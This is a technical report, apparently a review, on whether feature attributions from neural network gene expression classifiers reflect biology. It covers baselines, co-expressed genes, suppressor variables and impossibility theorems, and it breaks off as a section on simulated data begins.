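# Do a neural network's feature attributions reflect real biology? Evidence from gene expression classifiers

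## From an expression classifier to a list of important genes

Gene expression is how much RNA a cell makes from each of its genes at a given time. It differs between tissues, between healthy and diseased cells, and between patients who seem to have the same disease. For more than two decades, researchers have used expression measurements to train statistical models that distinguish such conditions, for example tumours from healthy tissue or one subtype of breast cancer from another. Many of the newer models are neural networks, which do not explain their predictions, so researchers compute a score for how much each gene contributed to a prediction. These scores are called *feature attributions*. Researchers then rank the genes by score and often report the top ones as biomarkers or as a clue to how the disease works.

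The practice is common. *Explainable artificial intelligence for omics data* (Toussaint, Leiser and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 405 papers that apply explanation methods to large-scale molecular data. Fewer than ten such papers appeared each year before 2017, but 92 appeared in 2022. The most frequent way to explain a trained model was to score the relevance of its features (166 papers), and the most frequent kind of data was gene expression (103 papers).

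Whether such a list reflects biology depends on four questions, and a yes to one does not answer the next. The questions are whether the list shows which genes the network relies on, whether another training run would give the same list, whether the genes' expression differs between the conditions, and whether the genes cause the condition.

### Expression data and the network

Most expression data now come from RNA sequencing, which measures messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell makes before it builds the protein. A laboratory extracts RNA from a piece of tissue and sequences it in fragments, called reads, and software matches each read to the gene it came from. The number of reads matched to a gene is its raw expression value. Bulk sequencing pools the RNA from all the cells in the tissue, so each value is an average over those cells. A tumour that has attracted many immune cells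 will therefore show high values for immune genes even if no individual cell has changed its gene expression.

van Hilten, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Designing interpretable deep learning applications for functional genomics*, put the number of genes in such data at about 24,000. Researchers rarely keep all of them. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling by statistical and machine learning approaches*, remove genes with very few reads in most samples, scale each sample so that its reads add up to one million, and take logarithms. They then standardise each gene, so that its mean over the training samples is 0 and its standard deviation 1. What remains is a matrix with one row per sample, one column per gene and a class label for each row. Their five matrices have between about 13,900 and 15,400 genes, and between 916 and 17,600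 samples.

The simplest neural network for such a matrix is the multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron of one layer connects to every neuron of the next. With one hidden layer and two classes it computes

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(b_2+W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1+W_1x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the row of expression values for one sample, and the $W$ and $b$ are weights and offsets that training adjusts. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $\sigma$ converts its input to a probability. With more than two classes, the softmax function replaces $\sigma$ and returns one probability per class.

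In one task, Bontonou and colleagues trained a network to separate breast tumours from healthy tissue, using 14,373 genes and 1,384 samples. The network has 287,541 parameters, which implies a hidden layer of only 20 neurons. After training on 60% of the samples, about 830, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for the two classes) of 99.4% on the rest. But it has more than 300 parameters for every training sample, too many for the data to determine them all. Co-expression, the correlation between the levels of different genes, adds to this problem because many genes can replace one another as predictors.

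### Scores for a single sample

Most methods compute $\phi_i$, the score of gene $i$ in one sample, by comparing the sample with something else. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a *baseline* $x'$, an input that represents the absence of whatever the network responds to. In expression work, the baseline is a reference expression profile. The choice of baseline matters, and what it represents depends on how the data are scaled. A row of zeros is the average training sample if the values are standardised, but if they are log counts it represents a tissue in which no gene is active, and no such tissue exists.

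**The plain gradient** is the slope of the output with respect to one gene, $\phi_i=\partial f/\partial x_i$, and needs no baseline. It measures how the prediction would respond to a tiny change in that gene's expression. It can miss an important gene if the function is flat at the sample. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that redundant inputs cause the same failure. If high expression of either of two genes is enough to settle the prediction, the gradient is zero for both genes in a sample where both are high. Resetting only one of them doesn't change the prediction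 either.

**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the flat spots by adding up slopes along the whole straight line from baseline to sample:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores then satisfy completeness, which means that they sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference in output between the sample and the baseline.

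The scores for a network with two genes and one neuron can be calculated by hand. Let $f=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$, with sample $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The output is 1 for the sample and 0 for the baseline. On the line between them, both genes have the value $\alpha$, and the output is $\max(0,\,2\alpha-1)$. Both slopes are 0 while $\alpha$ is below one half, because the neuron is off, and 1 when $\alpha$ is above one half. Each slope therefore integrates to 0.5, and multiplying by the gene's change from baseline, $1-0=1$, gives each gene a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

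If the baseline is $(1,0)$ instead and everything else stays the same, gene 1 no longer differs between baseline and sample, so its score is 0 and gene 2 receives the full 1. Both results are valid. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a similar example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and say that the two baselines correspond to different comparison questions. For a tumour classifier, a list of important genes might show what sets a sample apart from average healthy breast tissue or from the average tumour, and readers can't tell which unless the baseline is given.

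**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the foundation of a family of methods called SHAP. The idea is to reveal the genes to the network one after another and to record how much the expected output moves when gene $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders of arrival:

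$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ genes, $S$ is a set of genes already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the genes in $S$ are revealed. In the two-gene example, with hidden genes set to 0, revealing the first gene changes the output by 0 and revealing the second changes it by 1, whichever gene comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives each gene 0.5.

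The formula requires $2^n$ sets, about a million for 20 genes and far too many to compute for 14,000, so SHAP methods approximate the result. Kernel SHAP evaluates the network on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers of the network. GradientSHAP averages gradients as integrated gradients does, but over many baselines from the training data. Computing $v(S)$ also requires choosing values for the unrevealed genes. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ by conditioning on the revealed genes, but they allow the assumption that features are independent to make the calculation feasible. The missing values can then come from any other sample. Co-expressed genes violate that assumption, so the method evaluates the network on combinations of values that no tissue has.

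**DeepLIFT**, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also starts from a baseline, which they call the reference. At each neuron it divides the change in output by the change in input, both measured against the reference, and uses that ratio where the gradient method would use the slope. In the example the input to the neuron goes from $-1$ to $1$, a change of 2, and its output goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is 0.5, and so is each gene's score. **Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the output and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron passes on its share to its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it:

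$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the value of input $i$ times its weight to neuron $j$. Small details matter here too. Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), who compare six methods on tumour expression data in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods for high-dimensional transcriptome-based cancer survival*, leave the offsets $b$ out of the denominator. On the example this gives 0.5 to each gene. With the offset included, each gene would get 1 and the offset $-1$.

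For $f=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(1,1)$ the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, reference (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LRP, offset left out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

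Much of the agreement in the table arises because the two genes play identical roles. Without that symmetry, the methods can disagree. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the sample $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

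**Permutation importance** differs from all of these because it scores a gene over a whole dataset at once, and because it needs the true labels. The analyst shuffles one gene's values among the samples and measures how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{expected loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the feature intact}} .$$

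A value of 1 means the model does not depend on the feature, and a value of 2 means the model's loss doubles when the feature is shuffled. If two genes carry the same information and the network uses both, shuffling one may raise the loss only slightly, so both may score low.

### From many samples to one ranking

Apart from permutation importance, these methods yield one row of scores per sample. A study with 1,000 tumours has 1,000 rows, and somebody has to decide how to merge them. Bontonou and colleagues, who use integrated gradients, proceed in steps. They keep the training samples that the network classifies correctly, drop the signs of the scores, and divide each row by its overall length, so that no sample dominates. They then average within each class $c$:

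$$\phi_g^{\,c}=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{m=1}^{N_c}\frac{|\phi_g(x^m)|}{\lVert\phi(x^m)\rVert} .$$

When they study several classes, they average again across the classes and then sort the genes. Their baseline for tumours is the average healthy training sample, but for distinguishing 33 tumour types they use the average of all training samples.

Each of these steps discards information. Without signs, the list no longer shows whether high expression of a gene pushed the prediction towards "tumour" or away from it. Averaging hides subgroups. A gene that scores 0.5 in a tenth of the tumours and 0 in the rest gets the same average as a gene that scores 0.05 in all of them, though the first might mark a distinct subtype and the second a faint general trend. Leaving out the samples that the network gets wrong may remove the unusual patients. Finally, Zuo and colleagues, like Bontonou and colleagues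 in much of their analysis, work with the top 100 genes, a convenient cut-off that need not match any break in the biology.

### Four claims that a list can carry

A reader who meets the finished list can take it to mean any of four things, which need different evidence.

*The list describes the model.* This is faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution describes what the network computes, whether or not the network is right about biology. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (2025) adopts a similar definition from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg and contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a person. A list full of famous cancer genes is plausible but may still describe the network poorly. Some biologists use "faithfulness" in a stricter sense. The "mechanistic faithfulness" of *Toward trustworthy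 virtual cells* (2026) requires an explanation to agree with the results of intervening on cells, which this report covers under causation.

*The list is stable.* Stability is how little the attributions change after retraining with a different random seed, data split or architecture. A common measure is the overlap between the top 100 genes from different runs.

*The genes are associated with the class.* Their expression differs between, say, patients and healthy people in the population studied.

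*The genes are causal.* Changing their activity would change the condition.

Attributions can be faithful to each network and still rank genes differently from one network to another. Suppose two genes rise and fall together in every sample. A network that uses only gene 1 predicts as well as one that uses only gene 2, but a perfectly faithful attribution ranks gene 1 first for the former and gene 2 first for the latter. Fisher and colleagues call the set of all models whose expected loss lies within a small margin of a reference model's a *Rashomon set*, and they show that a feature can matter a great deal to some models in the set and very little to others. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable.

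A stable list of genes may still include genes that are not associated with the class. Ranking genes by their variance across samples, for example, gives the same list every time but ignores the class labels. A subtler case is the suppressor, a feature unrelated to the class that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. Suppose that gene A's expression reflects both the disease and the number of immune cells in the sample, that gene B's reflects only the number of immune cells, and that this number is unrelated to the disease. The best predictor is A minus B. Every training run may find it, and every faithful attribution method will then give B a high score, even though B has the same average expression in patients and healthy people.

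Genes associated with a disease are easy to find, and most of them may not cause it. In the breast data of Bontonou and colleagues, around 90% of all genes differ significantly between tumour and healthy tissue after correction for multiple testing, so almost any list of genes would pass a test for association. Most of those genes presumably respond to the tumour, or to some regulator that drives both them and the disease, and altering them would not cure it. In some tasks, the association is built into the labels. The PAM50 subtypes of breast cancer are defined by the expression of a fixed set of genes. Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, found 57 studies that predict these or similar subtypes with expression among the inputs, and none reported leaving out the genes that define the labels.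 If those genes receive the highest attributions, the network has partly relearned the procedure that produced its labels.

The word "cause" can also confuse readers, because a network's inputs do cause its outputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend a causal reading of Shapley values in this sense, but they stress that it applies to the algorithm and not to the features in the outside world. Setting a gene's value to zero in the matrix is an intervention on the network, and it doesn't show what silencing the gene would do in a cell.

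A list that accurately shows which genes the network used can still omit a gene that drives the disease, because the network may have used a co-expressed gene instead. Absence from the top 100 is therefore weak evidence that a gene doesn't drive the disease.

### Three kinds of artefact

A gene can wrongly receive a high score because of a fault in the attribution method, the particular trained model or the data. Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to tell by experiment whether the model or the method had caused a strange attribution, so they turned to mathematical axioms.

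An **explanation artefact** is a high score that comes from the attribution method rather than from the model's use of the gene. Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example that applies directly to expression. Two genes are either both on (1) or both off (0), with equal probability, and the network outputs the value of gene 1 and ignores gene 2. For a sample with both genes on, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the Shapley values divide this difference between the genes. If the method fills in hidden genes by conditioning on the visible ones, revealing gene 2 alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because gene 1 must be on too. Each gene then gets a Shapley value of 0.25, so half the credit goes to gene 2 even though the network ignores it. If the method fills in hidden genes without regard to the visible ones, gene 1 gets 0.5 and gene 2 gets 0.

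In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) observed the same thing in a health survey of 25,535 people, where body mass index received credit for the predictions of a mortality model that did not use it. They argue that this is not always a defect, because someone looking for disease genes cares little about one particular model and may want credit to spread over all the correlated genes that carry the signal. That is a fair point about discovery, but spreading credit this way makes the attributions less faithful to the model. A high-scoring gene may be informative about the disease, but its score is no longer evidence that the network used it.

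A **model artefact** is a high score that results from an arbitrary feature of training or architecture. Bontonou and colleagues note that multilayer perceptrons can converge to different solutions from different random starting weights. One seed might lead to a large weight on the first of two co-expressed genes, and another seed to a large weight on the second. Each gene would then top a list for no biological reason, even though both attributions would be faithful to their networks.

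A **data artefact** is a high score for a gene that predicts the class only because of how someone collected or processed the data. One dataset that Bontonou and colleagues use combines tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection of cancer samples, with non-diseased tissue from another project, GTEx. A single software pipeline processed all the reads, but no pipeline can undo differences in how the projects obtained and stored the tissue. If a gene's level depends on how long a sample waited before freezing, and that wait differed between the projects, the gene would help to separate "tumour" from "healthy" without having any part in cancer. Such a gene can pass every check on the network, because the network does use it and retrained networks do too. Detecting it requires information from outside the matrix, such as records of where each sample came from or data from patients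 elsewhere.

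## What the mathematics allows an attribution to show

Even an exactly computed attribution may not support the conclusion a biologist wants to draw. Some of the limits come from how the methods define a score and others from correlations in expression data, so faster computers and better approximations do not remove them.

### Choosing a baseline for expression data

In the two-gene example above, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ shifted all the credit to gene 2. The reason is easier to see in a linear model, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, where integrated gradients reduces to

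$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-x'_i).$$

A gene scores zero whenever its level in the sample equals its level in the baseline, however large its weight. Suppose a gene has a weight of 2, and its level is 3 in almost every tumour and 0 in healthy tissue. It scores 6 in almost every tumour if the baseline is average healthy tissue, but about 0 if the baseline is the average tumour, in which case genes that vary among tumours rank highest. Someone looking for a diagnostic marker would therefore want the healthy baseline, while someone looking for subtypes would want the tumour baseline.

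Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, discuss which baselines make sense in genomics. Their network predicts splicing, the process by which a cell selects which segments of a gene's transcript (exons) to keep. The inputs are 1,357 features of the surrounding sequence, so the results do not carry over directly to expression, but their objection to the usual all-zero baseline does. An exon of length zero has no biological meaning, so a row of zeros doesn't represent the absence of a signal.

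They try two kinds of replacement. For the first, they feed a vector of zeros to the decoder of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, and use the resulting profile as the baseline. For the second, they choose a comparison class for a biological reason and draw the baseline from it. To find what makes the hippocampus keep certain exons, for instance, they compare those exons with exons that every tissue keeps. They represent the comparison class by its median, by the centres of clusters within it, by a member close to the sample, or by random members. For a tumour classifier with healthy tissue as the comparison class, the choices would be as follows.

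| Baseline | What a high score means | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros on log counts | The gene's expression, compared with none at all, moves the output | No tissue has this profile |
| Median of healthy samples | The gene separates this tumour from typical healthy tissue | Medians taken gene by gene may match no real person |
| Cluster centres of healthy samples | The gene separates this tumour from one type of healthy tissue | The number of clusters is arbitrary |
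| Most similar healthy sample | The gene separates this tumour from its closest healthy counterpart | The score inherits the noise of one sample |
| Random healthy samples | The gene separates this tumour from healthy tissue on average | A stable average needs many draws |

All of these baselines except the zeros are defensible, but they can still produce different lists of genes. Integrated gradients also evaluates the network at every point on the straight line between the baseline and the sample, and those points may be unrealistic even when both ends are real profiles. The midpoint between a tumour and a healthy sample is roughly what a laboratory would measure in an equal mixture of the two tissues if expression is given as read counts, but not if it is on the log scale, which most studies use. Jha and colleagues also test curved paths that stay near observed samples, but these require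 further choices by the analyst.

### Co-expressed genes share credit arbitrarily

Let genes A and B have identical levels in every sample, and let A predict the outcome well. Then every model of the form

$$f=wA+(1-w)B$$

makes the same predictions, whatever the value of $w$. If the shared level is one unit above the baseline, integrated gradients gives A a score of $w$ and B a score of $1-w$. With $w=1$, A gets everything. With $w=3$, A gets 3 and B gets $-2$, so B appears to count against the very outcome that it predicts as well as A does. All of these scores are exact and faithful, and no amount of data of this kind could favour one split over another.

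In a neural network, the random starting weights determine how attribution is split between two identical inputs, A and B. Without a penalty on squared weights, each training step adjusts the weights from A and B to a given neuron by the same amount, so the difference between them stays what it was at the start. Many researchers add such a penalty to prevent overfitting, and it shrinks that difference and makes the split more even.

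Real genes are never identical, but strong correlation has nearly the same effect. Suppose two standardised genes, A and B, have a correlation of 0.95 and only A matters. A model that splits the weight equally between them estimates A with a mean squared error of 2.5% of A's variance. An error that small would barely change the accuracy of a classifier that already gets 99% of samples right.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves in four lines that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable. If a retrained model relies on feature B instead of feature A, a faithful ranking has to change, a stable one must not, and a complete one can't contain ties. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the argument. The paper also estimates how unevenly scores are split between two equally informative features. In gradient-boosted decision trees, the favoured feature's score is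 $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or about 5 times at a correlation of 0.9. In neural networks, the ratio depends on the starting weights. Averaging scores over many trained models restores stability, but the two features then tie.

The total score for a group of interchangeable genes is better determined than how it is divided among them. In the example, $w$ and $1-w$ add up to 1 for every $w$. Jha and colleagues use this by merging their 1,357 features into 781 groups of highly correlated features and adding up the scores in each. A study that takes absolute values before adding gets $3+2=5$ instead of 1 when $w=3$. The grouping also depends on the correlation threshold chosen. A group score can show that a network relies on, for example, a set of genes whose expression rises together in dividing cells, but it can't show which gene in the set is important.

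### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

The two ways of filling in hidden genes for Shapley values have names. *Interventional* Shapley values take the hidden genes from other samples, regardless of what the revealed genes look like. *Conditional* Shapley values, which some authors call observational, average only over cases that agree with the revealed genes:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

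Here $x_S$ contains the sample's values for the revealed genes, and $X_{\bar S}$ contains random values for the hidden genes. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent, which genes are not.

The gap between interventional and conditional scores depends on how correlated the genes are. The earlier example of a network that ignores gene 2 used two identical genes. Now let $f=x_1$, with both genes standardised and normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. The interventional scores are $x_1$ and 0, and the conditional scores are $x_1-\rho x_2/2$ and $\rho x_2/2$. In a sample where both genes lie one standard deviation above average and $\rho=0.9$, the interventional split is 1 to 0 and the conditional split is 0.55 to 0.45. When A and B are identical, conditional scores divide the credit equally for every $w$, so they are no longer arbitrary,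 but they also don't show how the particular network uses the two genes.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model", and conditional values are "true to the data". They support this with one experiment for each purpose. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan records to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because the top ten in the conditional ranking included some features that the model barely used.

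The second experiment used RNA sequencing data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined an artificial drug response as the sum of their expression values plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the ranking, because they passed credit from the genes the lasso kept to correlated genes it had dropped. Interventional values did about as well once they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. The better recovery therefore came from sharing credit among correlated genes, which either the model or the attribution method could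 do. Both models were linear, like the rule that generated the drug response, so the experiment is weak evidence about deep networks.

Conditional values can credit genes that the network ignores, and they depend on which genes the analyst includes in the explanation. In the health survey, Chen and colleagues explained a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Adding that index to the explanation reduced the relative importance of the other features, though the model was the same. Conditional values also require a model of how all the genes vary together, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies this as their disadvantage. For the 14,373 genes in the breast cancer task described earlier, a covariance matrix alone has about 103 million distinct entries to estimate from about 830 training samples, so the result must depend heavily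 on assumptions.

Interventional values avoid that estimate by evaluating the network on combinations that do not occur, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls an out-of-distribution problem. A case with two genes shows how much this can matter. Suppose both genes are on in half the samples and off in the other half, and the network correctly outputs 1 and 0. Let $p$ be its output when only gene 1 is on and $q$ its output when only gene 2 is on, neither of which ever happens. For a sample with both genes on, the interventional scores are

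$$\phi_1=\frac{1+p-q}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1+q-p}{4}.$$

The split depends only on $p$ and $q$, which no training sample constrains. Two networks can agree on every existing tissue and still have opposite attribution rankings.

Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional version of SHAP the correct way to drop a feature, and they think it is misguided to try to improve SHAP by making it conditional. They are right if the aim is to describe the network as a function, since a function also has values at impossible inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that unites the two versions. If a paper reports "SHAP values" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether a high-scoring gene affected the output at all.

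### Genes that only cancel noise

Co-expression spreads credit among genes that all predict the class. A suppressor can earn credit without predicting it. To put numbers on the earlier example with immune cells, let $y$ be $+1$ for patients and $-1$ for healthy people, in equal numbers, and let the variation in immune cells be standard normal noise $b$, independent of $y$. Then

$$A=y+b,\qquad B=b.$$

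A classifier that uses only A is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only B can do no better than chance. A classifier that subtracts B from A is always right, because $A-B=y$. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give this example for brain recordings, where the shared signal $b$ might be a heartbeat that reaches two sensors. They also construct a case in which the best classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one.

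Applied to $A-B$, with a baseline of zeros (the average sample), the methods give these results:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients or interventional Shapley, mean absolute score | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Conditional Shapley, mean absolute score | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Permutation: accuracy after shuffling the gene | 50% | 76% |
| Covariance of the gene with the output | 1 | 0 |

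Integrated gradients gives B a score of $-b$ in each sample. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is 0.80, so B gets more than two thirds as much credit as A. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives such results for a more general two-feature case. The best classifier uses the suppressor whenever its noise correlates with the noise in the informative feature, and most popular methods, including both versions of SHAP, then give the suppressor credit.

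Conditional Shapley values have the same problem, even though they take correlations into account. Martin and Haufe (2026) explain why in *cc-Shapley*, using an example about diabetes. A patient's blood glucose depends on whether the patient has diabetes and on how many carbohydrates were in a recent breakfast. The breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. But once the glucose reading is known to be high, a large breakfast can account for it, and diabetes becomes a less likely explanation. The Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective against the disease. Martin and Haufe's remedy requires a causal diagram of the variables, and nobody has one for thousands of genes.

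In expression data, suppression and co-expression together can produce a worse ranking than either would alone. Suppose ten genes all have the level $y+b$, and the network averages them before subtracting B. Each of the ten then has a mean absolute score of about 0.12, while B's remains 0.80. B would rank first, although it is the only one of the eleven genes with no association with the disease.

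The sign of a weight can also mislead. If B is slightly higher in patients, say $B=b+0.2y$, then $A-B=0.8y$ still classifies everyone correctly. B keeps its negative weight, so a reader would conclude that high expression of B is evidence against the disease, even though it is more common among patients.

An attribution that is faithful to the model should give B some importance, because accuracy falls from 100% to 84% without it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, accept that attributions can help a developer find and remove unused inputs, but they question what "using" a feature means here. The model's output equals $y$, so it does not vary with B across real samples. If a tissue sample contained more immune cells, A and B would rise together and the output would stay the same. B changes the output only when someone edits it in the data matrix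 and leaves A alone.

Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a separate requirement, the *statistical association property*, which a method has if a non-zero score implies that the feature is associated with the target. Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation lack this property, so they cannot establish association by themselves, even when they describe the model perfectly.

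It is unknown how often suppressors reach the top of real gene lists. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that their effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. In the breast cancer data, about 90% of genes differ between tumour and healthy tissue, so few could be pure suppressors. Inflated ranks and wrong signs are more likely errors there. In tasks with weaker signals, such as predicting which patients will respond to a drug, more genes could be pure suppressors because more could have no association with the outcome.

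The last row of the table shows a partial remedy, the covariance between a gene and the network's output. This covariance, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues call an activation pattern in the linear case, is zero for B. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in non-linear models. But as Martin and Haufe point out, a measure that examines genes one at a time can miss interactions between them. Suppose two genes are each high in half of all people, independently of each other, and the disease occurs exactly when one is high and the other low. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine it. A network can learn this pattern, but a gene-by-gene test will miss it. Researchers looking for such interactions with a network therefore cannot dismiss every high-scoring gene that fails an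 ordinary test of differential expression.

### What a score reveals about the network's response

Attribution scores can mislead even a reader who only wants to understand the network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many networks and methods, one cannot safely infer from a positive score that the output would rise if the gene's expression rose, or from a zero score that the output would not change.

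One gene is enough to show why. Take a baseline of 0 and a sample with expression 1. By completeness, the gene's score is $f(1)-f(0)$, which is 1 for each of these small networks:

| Network, for expression $x\ge 0$ | Score | Output if expression rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 1 | Rises |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 1 | Stays the same |
| $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 1 | Falls |

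The third network's output rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Its score equals the difference in output between the two ends but does not show whether the output is rising or falling at the sample.

The theorem extends this to many genes under four conditions. The method must be complete. It must also be *linear*, meaning here that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each gene, a gene's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range around the sample that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

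Under these conditions, for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class shows that behaviour and gives the gene that number as its score. A user who tries to tell two behaviours apart from the score alone can therefore do no better than guess in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of recognising one behaviour and specificity that of recognising the other. A rule that recognises "falling" at least 90% of the time can guarantee to recognise "rising" at most 10% of the time.

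Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem extends beyond the networks constructed in the proof, which training might never produce. In a simple family of polynomial models with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the true slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, perhaps because those networks were nearly linear. None of the datasets contained gene expression, and most of the tabular ones had only about ten features. The problem disappears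 for a linear network, so researchers who use a small network on expression data could usefully check how close it is to linear.

The theorem leaves several narrower questions open to a reliable answer. A complete attribution still divides the difference in output between sample and baseline, which is all that its definition promises. The plain gradient correctly gives the response to a sufficiently small change. For a larger change, the analyst can alter the gene's value in the matrix and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$. To detect whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature rises by up to $\delta$, $n$ random trials have a sensitivity of

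$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and raise no false alarms. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five trials per gene give 92%. Testing all 14,373 genes in the breast cancer task one at a time would take about 72,000 runs per sample, which is feasible for a small network. Combinations are far more expensive. Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost for ten features that change together at roughly 20,000 runs, and it grows exponentially with the number of features.

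The known rate $L$ is essential, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that such restrictions matter for attributions in general. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other samples more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and so are SHAP values if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative once the possible models are simple enough, for example functions with limited slope and curvature or trees of limited depth. If a gene's slope is 2 at the sample and the curvature never exceeds 1 in size, then raising its expression by one unit must raise the output by between 1.5 and 2.5. Without a limit on curvature, the same slope is compatible with any change in the output. Studies that publish gene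 rankings could report such a bound for their networks alongside the scores.

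## Simulated data in which the right genes are known

The mathematics shows how a gene list can go wrong but not how often it does. Researchers cannot measure how often using real tumours, because nobody has a complete list of the genes that matter in them. In a simulation, they choose the right genes first, generate data from them, train a network and count how many of those genes appear at the top of the ranking.

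### From classes to pathways to reads

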